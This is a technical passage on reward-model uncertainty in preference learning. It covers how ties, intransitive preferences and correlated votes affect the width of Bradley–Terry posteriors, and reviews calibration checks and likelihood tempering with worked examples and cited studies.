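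Liu and colleagues lacked human data, so they then asked two language models which HH-RLHF pairs were ties. Llama 3 labeled 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. Training with the Rao–Kupper likelihood did better against ordinary DPO as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose. None of these experiments measures uncertainty about the reward.

To construct their ties for translation, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they used a first round of DPO to find the pair with the smallest reward difference for each prompt, and treated that pair as tied. They fixed q at one half in both tie models.

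Ordinary DPO, which treated the slightly better answer in each tied pair as the winner, performed worse when trained with ties. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions, trained with ties, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained without them and stayed closer to the reference model. They were also better at telling ties from clear preferences. On held-out translations, the Rao–Kupper version classified 73% of pairs correctly. Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs classified 60% correctly and recognised just a third of the ties.

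Chen and colleagues report the standard deviation of the learned reward differences. On tied pairs, with the weakest pull towards the reference model, it was 13.2 for DPO trained on clear pairs, 2.0 for Davidson and 1.3 for Rao–Kupper. These figures measure the spread across pairs, not the width of a posterior, so a smaller one doesn't mean that the model is more certain about any one pair. They do allow a rough check of the scale calculation. At q = 1/2, Davidson differences should be about 1.5 times as large as Rao–Kupper ones near equality. Across three settings of the pull, the Davidson standard deviation on tied pairs was between 1.4 and 1.6 times the Rao–Kupper one.

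### Tie rates in real votes

Liu and colleagues say their main limitation is the scarcity of human-labelled ties, but votes collected to rank chatbots now include many. Ameli and colleagues analysed 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena votes on 129 chatbots, and 20.4% were ties. Under either tie model, q must be at least as high as the overall tie rate, because unequal options tie less often than equal ones. A Bradley–Terry posterior that counted these ties as half-wins would therefore be at least 12% too wide when the options are nearly equal.

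They compared counting ties as half-wins, dropping ties, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, and their own extensions of those two models. With a single tie parameter, Rao–Kupper fitted slightly better than Davidson. Its average log-loss per vote was 1.0095 against 1.0100, a difference of roughly 700 units of log-likelihood over the whole dataset. Neither model predicted ties well. Their extension lets the tie parameter depend on which two chatbots are competing. With ten extra parameters per chatbot, it cut the typical error in held-out tie counts from 67 to 32. With twenty, the error returned to 66 because the model overfitted.

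Counting ties as half-wins gave smaller errors on wins and losses than the basic tie models, but the comparison isn't fair because Bradley–Terry predicts two outcomes instead of three, and Ameli and colleagues scored it on data adjusted to match. They warn against comparing its likelihood directly with that of the tie models. They tested fit and prediction, but not the width of any interval.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question whether ties show that two chatbots are close. They studied 106,000 votes on text chatbots, 24,000 on search assistants and 30,000 on models that handle images, and ties made up 30–40% of each dataset. Ties were about equally common whether the two chatbots' ratings were close or far apart, though slightly less common among the most unequal tenth. In a sample of 3,000 votes, ties were 37% more likely on the queries that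 GPT-4.1 rated easiest, and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective.

They also ran four rating systems with and without updates for ties. Skipping the updates for ties improved predictions of later votes, including ties, by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% (relative). Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

This is good evidence against reading a tie as a sign that two chatbots are equally capable, but weaker evidence about the rewards of individual answers. If a question is easy, a strong and a weak chatbot may both answer it correctly, and a tie then correctly indicates that the answers are equally good. A reward model that scores answers can represent this, but a rating system with one number per chatbot cannot. The finding does cast doubt on using the same q for every query.

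The tie rate also depends on who is labelling. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), a study of search-assistant votes, GPT-4.1 labelled only 4.25% of single-turn queries as ties and had trouble recognising the ties that people had declared. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 13,952 human comparisons of arguments, in which ties were the least common verdict. Under one prompt, however, the small model Mistral-7B labelled 92% of comparisons as ties. Counting that many ties as half-wins would make the posterior at least 3.5 times too wide near equality. A modeller who mixes human and AI labels therefore needs a separate q for each kind of labeller.

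### Posteriors that include ties

Exact sampling is possible with ties too. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, Caron and Doucet (2010) derive a Gibbs sampler for the Rao–Kupper model that draws the tie parameter together with the ratings, so the posterior includes uncertainty about q. Each tie counts as a win for both sides, as the formula implies. They applied the sampler to 65,053 chess games between 8,631 players, fitting the first 95 months and predicting the last five. Predictions averaged over the posterior were more accurate than those from the single best-fitting ratings. They report prediction error but not coverage, so the experiment doesn't show whether the posterior had the right width.

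Arnaudo and colleagues do compute intervals. In their application, a language model compares two items, such as cover letters, and names the features on which they differ. Each feature has three possible outcomes: the first item is stronger, the second is stronger, or the model doesn't mention the feature. Their intervals use the sandwich variance, so in large samples they have the right width for the pseudo-true scores even if the gate is wrong. The fitted tie parameters varied by two orders of magnitude between features, and Arnaudo and colleagues note that the model can leave out a feature because it wasn't salient as well as because the items were similar.

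Their gate opens more steeply than Davidson's as the options move apart. In Davidson's model with known q, a win or a tie adds β²(1 − q)/4 to the curvature at equality. With the steeper gate and β = 1, a win adds 1/4 − q, which is negative if equally good options tie more than a quarter of the time. A vote for A can then widen the posterior around zero, because it is evidence that the options differ but leaves some doubt about which is better. The posterior may also have two peaks, in which case the curvature rule gives a misleading width.

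## What does the posterior look like when preferences are intransitive?

Every likelihood so far gives each option a single reward and predicts votes from the difference between two rewards. If A's reward is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's is above C's, so the model can't describe annotators who usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If annotators do choose this way, the posterior can be narrow and badly wrong.

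### What a single reward implies

Suppose annotators pick A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) lists three standard conditions on the probability that they pick A over C. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least one half, moderate stochastic transitivity at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, and strong stochastic transitivity at least the larger. The conditions concern probabilities, so a few contradictory votes don't violate them.

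The Bradley–Terry likelihood always satisfies the strong form. The reward difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. Neither of those two differences is negative, so the sum is at least as large as each, and σ turns a larger difference into a higher probability. This holds for every positive β, and for any other curve in place of σ that rises with the reward difference.

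Bradley–Terry requires more than strong transitivity because it makes log-odds add exactly. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C 84% of the time. If A instead beat C 75% of the time, the preferences would satisfy strong transitivity but contradict Bradley–Terry. A rate of 60% would satisfy only weak transitivity, and 40% would create a cycle.

### A three-way cycle

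Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 90 of 100 comparisons, and let β = 1. The Bradley–Terry likelihood depends on the votes only through each option's total number of wins. Here every option wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so for any prior on the rewards, the posterior is the same as if every pair had split 50–50.

With a flat prior, it peaks at equal rewards. The n comparisons between A and B determine their reward difference with variance 4/n. The comparisons with C provide a second, indirect estimate with variance 4/n + 4/n = 8/n. Combining the two gives a precision of n/4 + n/8, so

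posterior variance of each reward difference ≈ 8/(3n).

With n = 100 comparisons per pair, the posterior standard deviation of the reward difference between A and B is 0.16, and the 95% interval of ±0.32 implies that A beats B between 42% and 58% of the time. The observed rate is 90%, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.20, more than 13 standard deviations from the centre of the posterior. With 10,000 comparisons per pair, the implied range narrows to 49.2–50.8%, so more data concentrates the posterior around near-random choice even though the annotators' choices are highly predictable.

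*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with rock-paper-scissors. If one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors, the result of every game is certain, but Bradley–Terry gives each player a 50% chance of winning.

The pseudo-true value here is equal rewards, and the interval is too wide for that value. Votes that split 90–10 vary less than the coin tosses that equal rewards imply, so the posterior's peak would vary between datasets with a standard deviation of only 0.10. Changing β doesn't help, because the centre stays at zero. Raising the likelihood to a power could widen the interval until it reached 2.20, but the power would have to be about 1/47, which is equivalent to having about six votes instead of 300.

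### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The combinatorial Hodge decomposition splits a table of pairwise log-odds into a ranking part, which a single reward can explain, and a cyclic part, which it can't. When every pair has a log-odds value, each option's score is its average log-odds against all the options, counting zero for itself. The differences between scores form the ranking part, and the remainder is the cyclic part. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the table's sum of squares.

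In the three-way cycle, A has log-odds of +2.20 against B and −2.20 against C, which average to zero. The log-odds for B and for C also average to zero, so the ranking part is zero for every pair and the whole 2.20 is cyclic.

In a more informative, mixed case, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 50% of the time.

| Pair | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part | Bradley–Terry fit |
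|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0.58 |
| B over C | 2.20 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0.58 |
| A over C | 0 | 1.46 | −1.46 | 1.15 |

The Bradley–Terry fit is close to the ranking part but doesn't equal it, because the decomposition averages log-odds while Bradley–Terry matches numbers of wins, and σ, which converts log-odds to win probabilities, is nonlinear. Okahara and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry may therefore not recover the ranking part from yes-or-no votes, even when every pair is compared equally often.

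After 100 comparisons per pair, the posterior standard deviations are 0.17 for neighbouring options and 0.18 for A and C. The 95% intervals still contain the ranking part, but they miss the actual log-odds by nine and six standard deviations, respectively. After 1,000 comparisons per pair, the intervals miss the ranking part too.

### Coverage with and without a cyclic part

Okahara and colleagues measured this effect in simulations. They generated log-odds for the 45 pairs among ten items, scaled them to a root mean square of 1, and drew 20 comparisons per pair. They varied how much of the log-odds came from observed attributes of each pair (covariates), using nine settings with 100 replications of each.

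Their intransitive model adds a cyclic part to the Bradley–Terry log-odds. With ten items, the ranking part has nine free dimensions and the cyclic part has 36. A horseshoe prior pulls each cyclic dimension towards zero but lets those with strong support in the data stay large. They ran a Gibbs sampler for 10,000 iterations and discarded the first 2,000. The table gives results for 95% intervals, averaged over all nine settings. It includes the clustered model of Spearing and colleagues, which sorts pairs into a few levels of intransitivity.

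| Model | Coverage of log-odds | Mean length | Coverage of ranking part | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 35.9% | 0.78 | 92.4% | 0.78 |
| Clustered (Spearing and colleagues) | 66.9% | 1.01 | – | – |
| With a cyclic part | 92.9% | 1.74 | 94.9% | 0.85 |
| With a cyclic part and covariates | 92.2% | 1.45 | 94.8% | 0.73 |

The lengths in the first and third rows follow from the curvature rule. With N options and n comparisons per pair, the argument for the three-way cycle gives a variance of 8/(nN) for each reward difference. For ten items and 20 comparisons per pair, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the interval is 0.78 long, as reported. Estimating each pair from only its own 20 votes would give a variance of 4/n and an interval 1.75 long, almost the same as with a cyclic part.

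Assuming transitivity therefore makes the posterior narrower by a factor of √(N/2), or 2.2 for ten options, because a vote between A and D also provides indirect evidence about the difference between A and B. A model that allows any cyclic pattern loses nearly all of this indirect evidence for the log-odds, but keeps most of it for the ranking part.

The two coverage figures for plain Bradley–Terry are compatible because they measure coverage of different targets. The model's interval lies close to the ranking part and has about the right width for it. The actual log-odds also contain the cyclic part, which by design made up about 65% of their squared size on average (half of what the covariates didn't explain, plus about 36/45 of what they did). A typical cyclic part was therefore about 0.8, while the interval extended only 0.39 to either side. If the cyclic parts are roughly normal, the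 interval should contain the log-odds 36% of the time, which matches the simulation.

More items make the mismatch worse. With 30 items, the plain interval shrank to 0.45, and its coverage fell to 21.2% for the log-odds and 89.6% for the ranking part. The latter drop is presumably because the distortion in the mixed example matters more when the interval is narrower.

The researchers simulated the data from their own model, which favours that model in the comparison. Every dataset also had a large cyclic part, so the simulations don't measure how much allowing for cycles hurts performance when there are none. With 30 items and log-odds half as large, coverage with a cyclic part but no covariates fell to 88.2%, perhaps because the horseshoe prior pulled real but weak cycles towards zero.

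The posterior over log-odds also gives a probability that the options can be ranked at all, which is the share of draws that satisfy weak transitivity. When Okahara and colleagues applied this to animal contests, none of the retained draws satisfied weak transitivity for 10,693 fights among ten canaries, while 63% of draws did for 503 conflicts among nine guanacos. The canary records cover ten months, and dominance between males and females could reverse in the breeding season, so pooling over time may have created some of the cycles.

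### Sharing intransitivity between pairs

Spearing and colleagues propose a compromise between using one number per option and one number per pair. They add a term θ to the log-odds of each pair, but allow only a few distinct values of θ, so many pairs can share the same value. Options can also share a skill level. The number of levels is unknown, so they use a reversible-jump sampler, a Markov chain that moves between models with different numbers of parameters.

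The model was tested on nine seasons of American League baseball by repeatedly training it on 70% of the games and predicting the rest. Its total improvement in log-loss over coin tossing was 2.8 times that of Bradley–Terry. For the 2018 season, the probability that no pairs were intransitive fell from 14% under the prior to practically zero under the posterior.

Letting pairs share levels of intransitivity makes the intervals shorter. In 2018 Baltimore won 11 of 19 games against Tampa Bay, a much stronger team. The estimated deviation from Bradley–Terry was 0.78, with an interval from 0.36 to 1.22. Those 19 games alone would give an interval of about ±0.9, twice as wide. The shorter interval is justified only if pairs actually share levels. In the simulations of Okahara and colleagues they didn't, which may explain the clustered model's short intervals and 66.9% coverage.

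### The answer depends on which pairs people compare

When annotators compare each pair in the three-way cycle equally often, the fitted rewards are equal. If they instead compare A with B 300 times and the other two pairs 100 times each, with the same 90% win rates, the fitted reward for A is 0.49 above C's, and C's is 0.49 above B's. The difference between A and C has a posterior standard deviation of 0.16, so the posterior probability that A is better than C is about 99.9%, even though C won 90 of their 100 comparisons. If annotators compared C with A most often, C would have the highest fitted reward and A the lowest.

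*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence defining the pseudo-true reward weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. When some reward function fits every pair exactly, the weights don't affect the fitted probabilities. Otherwise, they determine which pairs the model fits poorly.

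They also prove that Bradley–Terry holds exactly if the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two separate generators. Synthetic comparisons built from a "good" and a "bad" generator will therefore fit a single reward by construction, so the fit is not evidence that people's preferences are transitive.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, study the case in which a language model generates both answers. They show that the best-fitting reward reproduces each answer's average win rate against the model's other answers. Suppose this reward mispredicts one pair and the language model starts producing one answer of that pair more often. The other answer's average win rate then changes by a different amount than the old reward predicts, so the best-fitting reward must change too. They conclude (Theorem 2) that whenever Bradley–Terry can't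 represent the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution that generated the answers. In the example above, a language model that produces A and B three times as often as C would give the 3:1:1 mix of comparisons.

Training changes which answers a language model produces, so the pseudo-true reward can shift even if people's preferences stay the same. An active learner that chooses informative pairs can also shift it. The width of the reward posterior doesn't reflect this dependence on which pairs are compared, because the posterior is computed as if the choice of pairs were irrelevant to the rewards.

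Balanced comparisons at least give every option the same opponents. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that rankings of language models depended on which baseline model the others were compared with. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry to the results raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, so Bradley–Terry can still produce a useful ranking even though it misses cycles.

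### How often do cycles occur?

Noise alone produces many cycles when each pair has only one vote. If a Bradley–Terry annotator with β = 1 compares three options whose rewards are spaced one unit apart, the three answers form a cycle 13% of the time, or 25% if the options are equally good. Both directions of the cycle are equally likely under Bradley–Terry, so only repeated votes that keep favouring the same direction are evidence of a real cycle.

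Raw counts of contradictory answers can be misleading. Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Non-Transitive Pair Comparison Data*, asked 46 people which of two synthetic sounds better evoked human movement. Each person judged 30 random pairs from a set of 12 sounds, and 37 people (80%) contradicted themselves. But roughly 80% would contradict themselves even if every listener had a fixed ranking and gave a wrong answer one time in ten. Crispino and colleagues therefore model the contradictions as mistakes around each person's own ranking.

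More recent measurements are mostly of language models acting as judges. Xu and colleagues had two judges compare answers from three language models to the same instruction, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0–8.5% of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21–23%, which is close to the 25% that coin tossing would give. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when all three models were of similar quality, as expected for near-ties. After averaging over instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models.

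Those judges are old, and newer ones are probably more consistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examined 20 language models and found that the probability of a cycle was lower in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 on questions from Quora. Models that strongly favoured one position in the prompt were more likely to have intransitive preferences. Excluding those models left 14, and the correlation was −0.60.

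Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used repeated votes to separate structure from sampling noise. Seven open-weight models compared every pair among 50 items for each of four tasks: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and whom a runaway car should hit. For each triple of items, the researchers measured how far the choice probabilities fell short of strong transitivity. They then simulated the shortfall that noise would produce if choice probabilities rose steadily with the gap between the items' average win rates.

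The observed shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed fixed. The typical excess ranged from almost nothing for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to nine percentage points for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas. In one clear cycle, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

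Preferences can violate strong transitivity without forming a cycle. The variance-aware reward model described earlier gives each answer its own noise level. Suppose A, B and C have mean rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and normal noise with standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. Then B beats C 92% of the time, while A beats C only 74% of the time. This violates strong transitivity, but the ranking A, B, C still predicts the majority choice for every pair.

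Chawla and colleagues suggest instead that each language model mixes several transitive orderings and draws on one of them for each answer. A mixture of up to five orderings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. But for some combinations of model and task, such as Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, the mixture reduced to one ordering even though the transitivity test had rejected a single ordering. On factual tasks, the extra orderings seemed to reflect confusion about particular items. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in some orderings and 41st in another.

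### Cycles from pooling people

A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one person ranks three answers C, A, B, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Pooling their votes would again give a posterior centred on equal rewards, although each person has a definite favourite. If three people rank three answers independently and at random, the chance of such a majority cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%.

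Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human votes on the car dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, represented a preference for protecting children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, represented a preference for protecting high-status people such as doctors and executives, and a third had 15%. Because the votes were pooled from many people, these components are better evidence that people differ from one another than that individuals have intransitive preferences.

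If a preference cycle arises because people disagree, a separate reward function for each person or group can still be transitive. If individuals themselves choose cyclically, no scalar reward can represent their preferences, so the model has to score pairs of answers directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one such model, which represents each answer as a vector and computes a preference score from the two vectors, with the sign reversing when the answers are swapped.

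Most preference datasets for language models can't show whether either remedy is necessary. A cycle can appear only if annotators compare at least three answers to the same prompt in a closed loop, and these datasets typically contain one pair per prompt. Okahara and colleagues ran simulations with 20 items and half the pairs missing. Without covariates, their 95% intervals for the log-odds of the missing pairs were 3.5 long on average. Bradley–Terry would give much shorter intervals for such pairs, but only because it assumes there are no cycles.

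## How can one test whether the width is right?

A reward posterior can have the wrong width because the computation failed or because the likelihood describes the annotators badly. The checks that come with sampling software test only the computation.

### Checks on the computation

Practitioners run several chains from different starting points and check that they converge to the same distribution. They also estimate the effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the chain's correlated draws.

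Simulation-based calibration is a stricter test. The modeller draws a reward function from the prior, simulates votes from it with the model's own likelihood, computes the posterior, and records the true value's rank among the posterior samples. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, point out that earlier versions of the test could not detect a sampler that ignores the data and returns the prior. Their version also ranks quantities that depend on the data, such as the likelihood of the votes, and can in principle detect any error in the computed posterior.

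Coverage on self-simulated data has the same limitation, as the prior-only intervals for Bayesian Pairwise Merging showed. Shen and colleagues also warn that when only a few weights are large, average coverage can hide intervals that miss those weights.

None of these tests can reveal a wrong rationality coefficient, because the simulated annotators always have the coefficient the modeller assumed. In the earlier angle example, with β_a = 4 and β_h = 1, the nominal 95% interval covers the true angle 95% of the time on data simulated from the model, but only 63% on the annotators' data.

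### Asking the same question twice

If a person picks A with probability p and answers independently each time, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging this over the pairs and the posterior gives a predicted reversal rate. In the angle example, the model with β_a = 4 predicts reversals on 18% of pairs, while the annotators reverse themselves on 41%. Fifty repeated questions would produce about 21 reversals instead of the predicted 9, which is enough to reject the assumed coefficient.

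More reversals than the model predicts suggest that β_a is too high, or that someone filtered the training labels for agreement. If there are fewer than predicted and the scale of the rewards is fixed, β_a is probably too low. If the scale is free, the model can fit the overall level of noise, so too few reversals means that some of what it treats as noise is stable. Annotators may have lasting differences in taste or respond to a feature that the model leaves out. On the evenly split kidney pair, for example, a pooled model predicts reversals half the time, but the individual answers imply only about 24%.

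Repeated questions have to be far enough apart that annotators don't remember their first answer, since memory makes them look more reliable than they are.

### Predicting new answers

Another check compares predictions with votes on pairs held out of the fit. The modeller groups these pairs by predicted log-odds and plots the observed log-odds in each group against the predicted log-odds. In the angle example, only about 62% choose A where the model predicts 88%. The points lie on a line with slope β_h/β_a, or a quarter, apart from a small error in the direction of the weights. A hundred held-out votes are enough to estimate the slope to within about 0.07.

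If the line is straight but has the wrong slope, β is probably set wrong. If the curve gets steeper for clear pairs, the labels may be majority verdicts that the model treats as single votes. If the observed rate levels off well below 100%, some annotators may be clicking at random even when the choice is clear.

The modeller can use the same grouping to test the treatment of ties. If one tie parameter fits all questions, ties should become rarer as the predicted difference grows, so a flat tie rate suggests that the parameter varies between questions. To test how votes are counted, the modeller can look at several votes on each held-out pair. If the votes on a pair miss the prediction in the same direction more often than independent votes would, they aren't independent evidence.

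Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, applied this kind of check to language models that judge chatbot answers. Each judge graded both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and the average difference was the score s. Kargi and Salinas converted s into a choice probability, σ(βs), and compared it with human votes from Chatbot Arena. For the judge Qwen3-32B, β = 1 gave an expected calibration error of 0.14, meaning that predicted probabilities and observed frequencies differed by 14 percentage points on average. Fitting β to the human votes gave a value of 0.50 and reduced the error to 0.03. The fitted values for the other seven judges lay between 0.36 and 0.60, so all eight were too confident at β = 1. Qwen3-32B had the lowest calibration error of the eight, so the others presumably fit less well. β is identifiable here because the judge's scores fix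 the scale, just as a known reward does when people are told what to pursue.

They then rated 55 chatbots from the judges' verdicts. Entering each verdict as a plain win, loss or tie gave nearly the right ranking but rated strong chatbots too high and weak ones too low. Using σ(βs) as a soft label instead, a method they call Soft-Elo, reduced the average error against human ratings from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points. The rank correlation with the human leaderboard barely changed, so a ranking test would have missed the problem.

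### Counting cycles

To test transitivity, the modeller simulates votes on the same comparisons from each posterior draw, counts the cyclic triples, and compares the counts with the observed number. In the earlier mixed case, A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, but A and C split evenly. With one vote per pair, the Bradley–Terry fit predicts a cycle in 20% of triples, but the actual rate is 41%.

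Noise alone also produces cycles, so finding more of them than the model predicts may only mean that β_a is too high. For three options with rewards one unit apart, a model with β_a = 4 predicts cycles in fewer than one triple in a thousand, while annotators with β_h = 1 produce them in 13% of triples. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes a study that used transitivity to judge the reliability of experts, in effect treating cycles as a sign of low rationality.

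Repeated votes distinguish between the two explanations. As Spearing and colleagues note, Bradley–Terry predicts the same probability for A over C whichever third option is used to compute it. In the mixed case, the direct votes give log-odds of 0, but adding the log-odds for A over B and B over C gives 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.40. Lowering β rescales every difference in the model but can't close that gap, so the transitivity assumption is wrong.

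### Refitting under other assumptions

Some assumptions remain uncertain after these tests because the annotators are no longer available or the dataset has only one vote per pair. The modeller can then refit the posterior under several plausible versions of those assumptions and report how the width changes. The table does this for the earlier dataset of 110 votes for A, 90 for B and 100 ties. It uses a flat prior, the curvature rule, and a tie rate of one third when A and B have equal reward. "Shared influence" means the votes came in panels of three, with a correlation of 0.5 within each panel.

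| Assumptions | Peak of Δ | Standard deviation | Relative width | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson ties, β = 1, independent votes | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 92% |
| As above, but β = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 92% |
| As above, but β = 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 92% |
| β = 1, ties as half-wins | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 88% |
| β = 1, shared influence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 84% |
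| β = 1, half-wins and shared influence | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.22 | 79% |

Which assumption matters depends on how people use the posterior. Someone who only wants to know whether A is better can ignore β but needs to know whether the votes are independent. Someone who subtracts a fixed penalty per unit of standard deviation, or stops collecting labels at a fixed width, needs to measure β first. The last row shows that two modest changes can add up to a large one, so it is worth changing assumptions together as well as one at a time.

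A refit shows how sensitive the answer is but gives no evidence about which row is correct. If every row makes the same mistaken assumption, such as transitivity, the rows may agree closely and all be wrong.

### Calibrated choices, uncalibrated rewards

A model can predict votes perfectly and still have a posterior of the wrong width. In the seven-to-three vote with a flat prior on Δ, raising the likelihood to a power η gives a Beta(7η, 3η) posterior for the choice probability p, which has mean 0.7 for every η. The predicted chance that the next annotator picks A is therefore always 70%. This means that no test on one new vote per pair can distinguish these posteriors, even though the standard deviation of Δ at β = 1 falls from 3.9 at η = 0.1 to 0.22 at η = 10.

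Predictions for several new votes on the same pair depend on η. If ten more people vote, the predicted number of votes for A has a standard deviation of 1.95 at η = 1 and 1.51 at η = 10. The modeller would need new panels on many pairs to detect a difference this small.

A more direct test is to fit the model separately to two halves of the data that share no annotators and no pairs. If the posterior has the right width, the squared difference between the two estimates should on average equal the sum of the two posterior variances. In the angle example with β_a = 4, the squared difference would average 4.85 times that sum. With dozens of weights, a single split gives dozens of comparisons. But the posteriors from both halves concentrate on the same pseudo-true value, so the test can't detect that this value is wrong.

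Kargi and Salinas also treated the two kinds of calibration as separate problems. After calibrating the judges' choice probabilities, they still found a gap between judge-based and human ratings, and they used conformal prediction to set the width of their intervals. This method divides the absolute error of each past estimate by its standard error. For a nominal 90% interval, it multiplies the new estimate's standard error by roughly the 90th percentile of those ratios. If the standard errors captured all of the error and the error were normally distributed, the multiplier would be about 1.64.

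The resulting intervals covered 92–96% of held-out chatbots, and Soft-Elo made them 39–70% narrower than plain verdicts did. The coverage guarantee requires new chatbots to resemble the old ones and the target to be observable. Here the target is the rating on the human leaderboard, but the weights in a reward function have no such reference value.

### Choosing a likelihood power

When a check shows that the width is wrong and the modeller can't remove the cause, they can temper the likelihood by raising it to a power η. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compares four rules for choosing η from the data.

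Peter Grünwald's SafeBayes goes through the data in order. At each step it draws parameters from the tempered posterior based on the earlier observations and measures how badly they predict the next one. It picks the η between 0 and 1 with the smallest total loss.

Two other rules set η by matching information. Holmes and Walker compare how much the actual observations move the posterior with how much one observation would be expected to move it if the fitted model were right. Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the tempered posterior to the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data. With one unknown, their target is η = V/J, the average curvature divided by the average squared slope. In the angle example with β_a = 4, this is 1/4.85, or about 0.21.

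Syring and Martin's generalised posterior calibration algorithm tunes η directly for coverage. It treats the best-fitting value from the real data as the truth, resamples the data with replacement many times (the bootstrap), and computes a tempered 95% credible region for each resample. It lowers η if fewer than 95% of the regions contain the best-fitting value and raises η if more do.

Wu and Martin tested the rules on simulated data, using models that were wrong in known ways. In the linear regression, the model assumed constant noise, while the standard deviation of the actual noise varied between 0.01 and 1 depending on one input. In the logistic regression, the actual response curve had a different shape from σ, and the quantity of interest was the point at which both answers are equally likely. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% regions with 400 observations.

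| Rule | Linear, severe error (chosen η) | Logistic, mild error | Logistic, severe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior calibration | 95% (0.53) | 91% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 84% (0.78) | 93% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 81% (0.89) | 89% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 69% (1.25) | 89% | 24% |

Only the calibration algorithm reached nominal coverage in the severe linear case, and Wu and Martin note that it has no formal proof of validity. In the severe logistic case every rule failed, and coverage fell as the data grew. With the calibration algorithm, it was 74% at 100 observations, 53% at 200 and 24% at 400. The posterior was narrowing around the wrong point, much as the angle posterior settled at 61° instead of 45° when one feature varied more than the other. The algorithm can't detect this error because its bootstrap uses the wrong point as the true value.

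Wu and Martin restored coverage by replacing the likelihood with a loss that counts wrong predictions. With this loss and the calibration algorithm, the intervals covered the true point 96% of the time at 400 observations, but they were almost three times as long. A preference model could similarly count misranked pairs. This loss would constrain the direction of the weights but not their length, since doubling every weight changes no ranking.

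With preference data, the bootstrap's result depends on which units it resamples. Suppose 300 people judge one pair in panels of three, with a correlation of 0.5 between votes within a panel. The Bradley–Terry fit reproduces the vote share exactly, so a rule that treats the votes as independent will return η ≈ 1. Both matching rules do this, and so does the calibration algorithm when it resamples single votes. Resampling whole panels gives the correct value, η ≈ ½. When each annotator labels many pairs, the modeller should resample annotators.

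Computing time is another obstacle, because the calibration algorithm needs a new posterior for every resample at every candidate power η. If each run took five minutes, as it did for Bayesian REX, 200 resamples would take about 17 hours for each value of η.

### When the shape is wrong

Raising the likelihood to a power η multiplies every posterior variance by the same factor, 1/η, so it corrects the variances only if they are all wrong by the same factor.

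Suppose the 20 annotators who label 100 pairs each agree about accuracy but differ in how much they value length. With the same correlation of 0.05 as before, the actual variance for the length weight is 5.95 times the posterior variance, while the posterior variance for the accuracy weight is correct.

| Power | Coverage for length | Coverage for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 95% |
| 0.41 | 79% | 99.8% |
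| 0.17 | 95% | over 99.99% |

Every choice of η makes at least one of the intervals wrong. An algorithm that calibrates a joint region for both weights could reach 95% coverage overall and still leave the interval for the length weight too narrow.

The sandwich variance V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n corrects each direction separately. To allow for correlated labels, the modeller estimates J by adding up the slopes of the log-likelihood over each annotator's labels and then squaring the sums. This requires many annotators and enough data for the normal approximation to hold.

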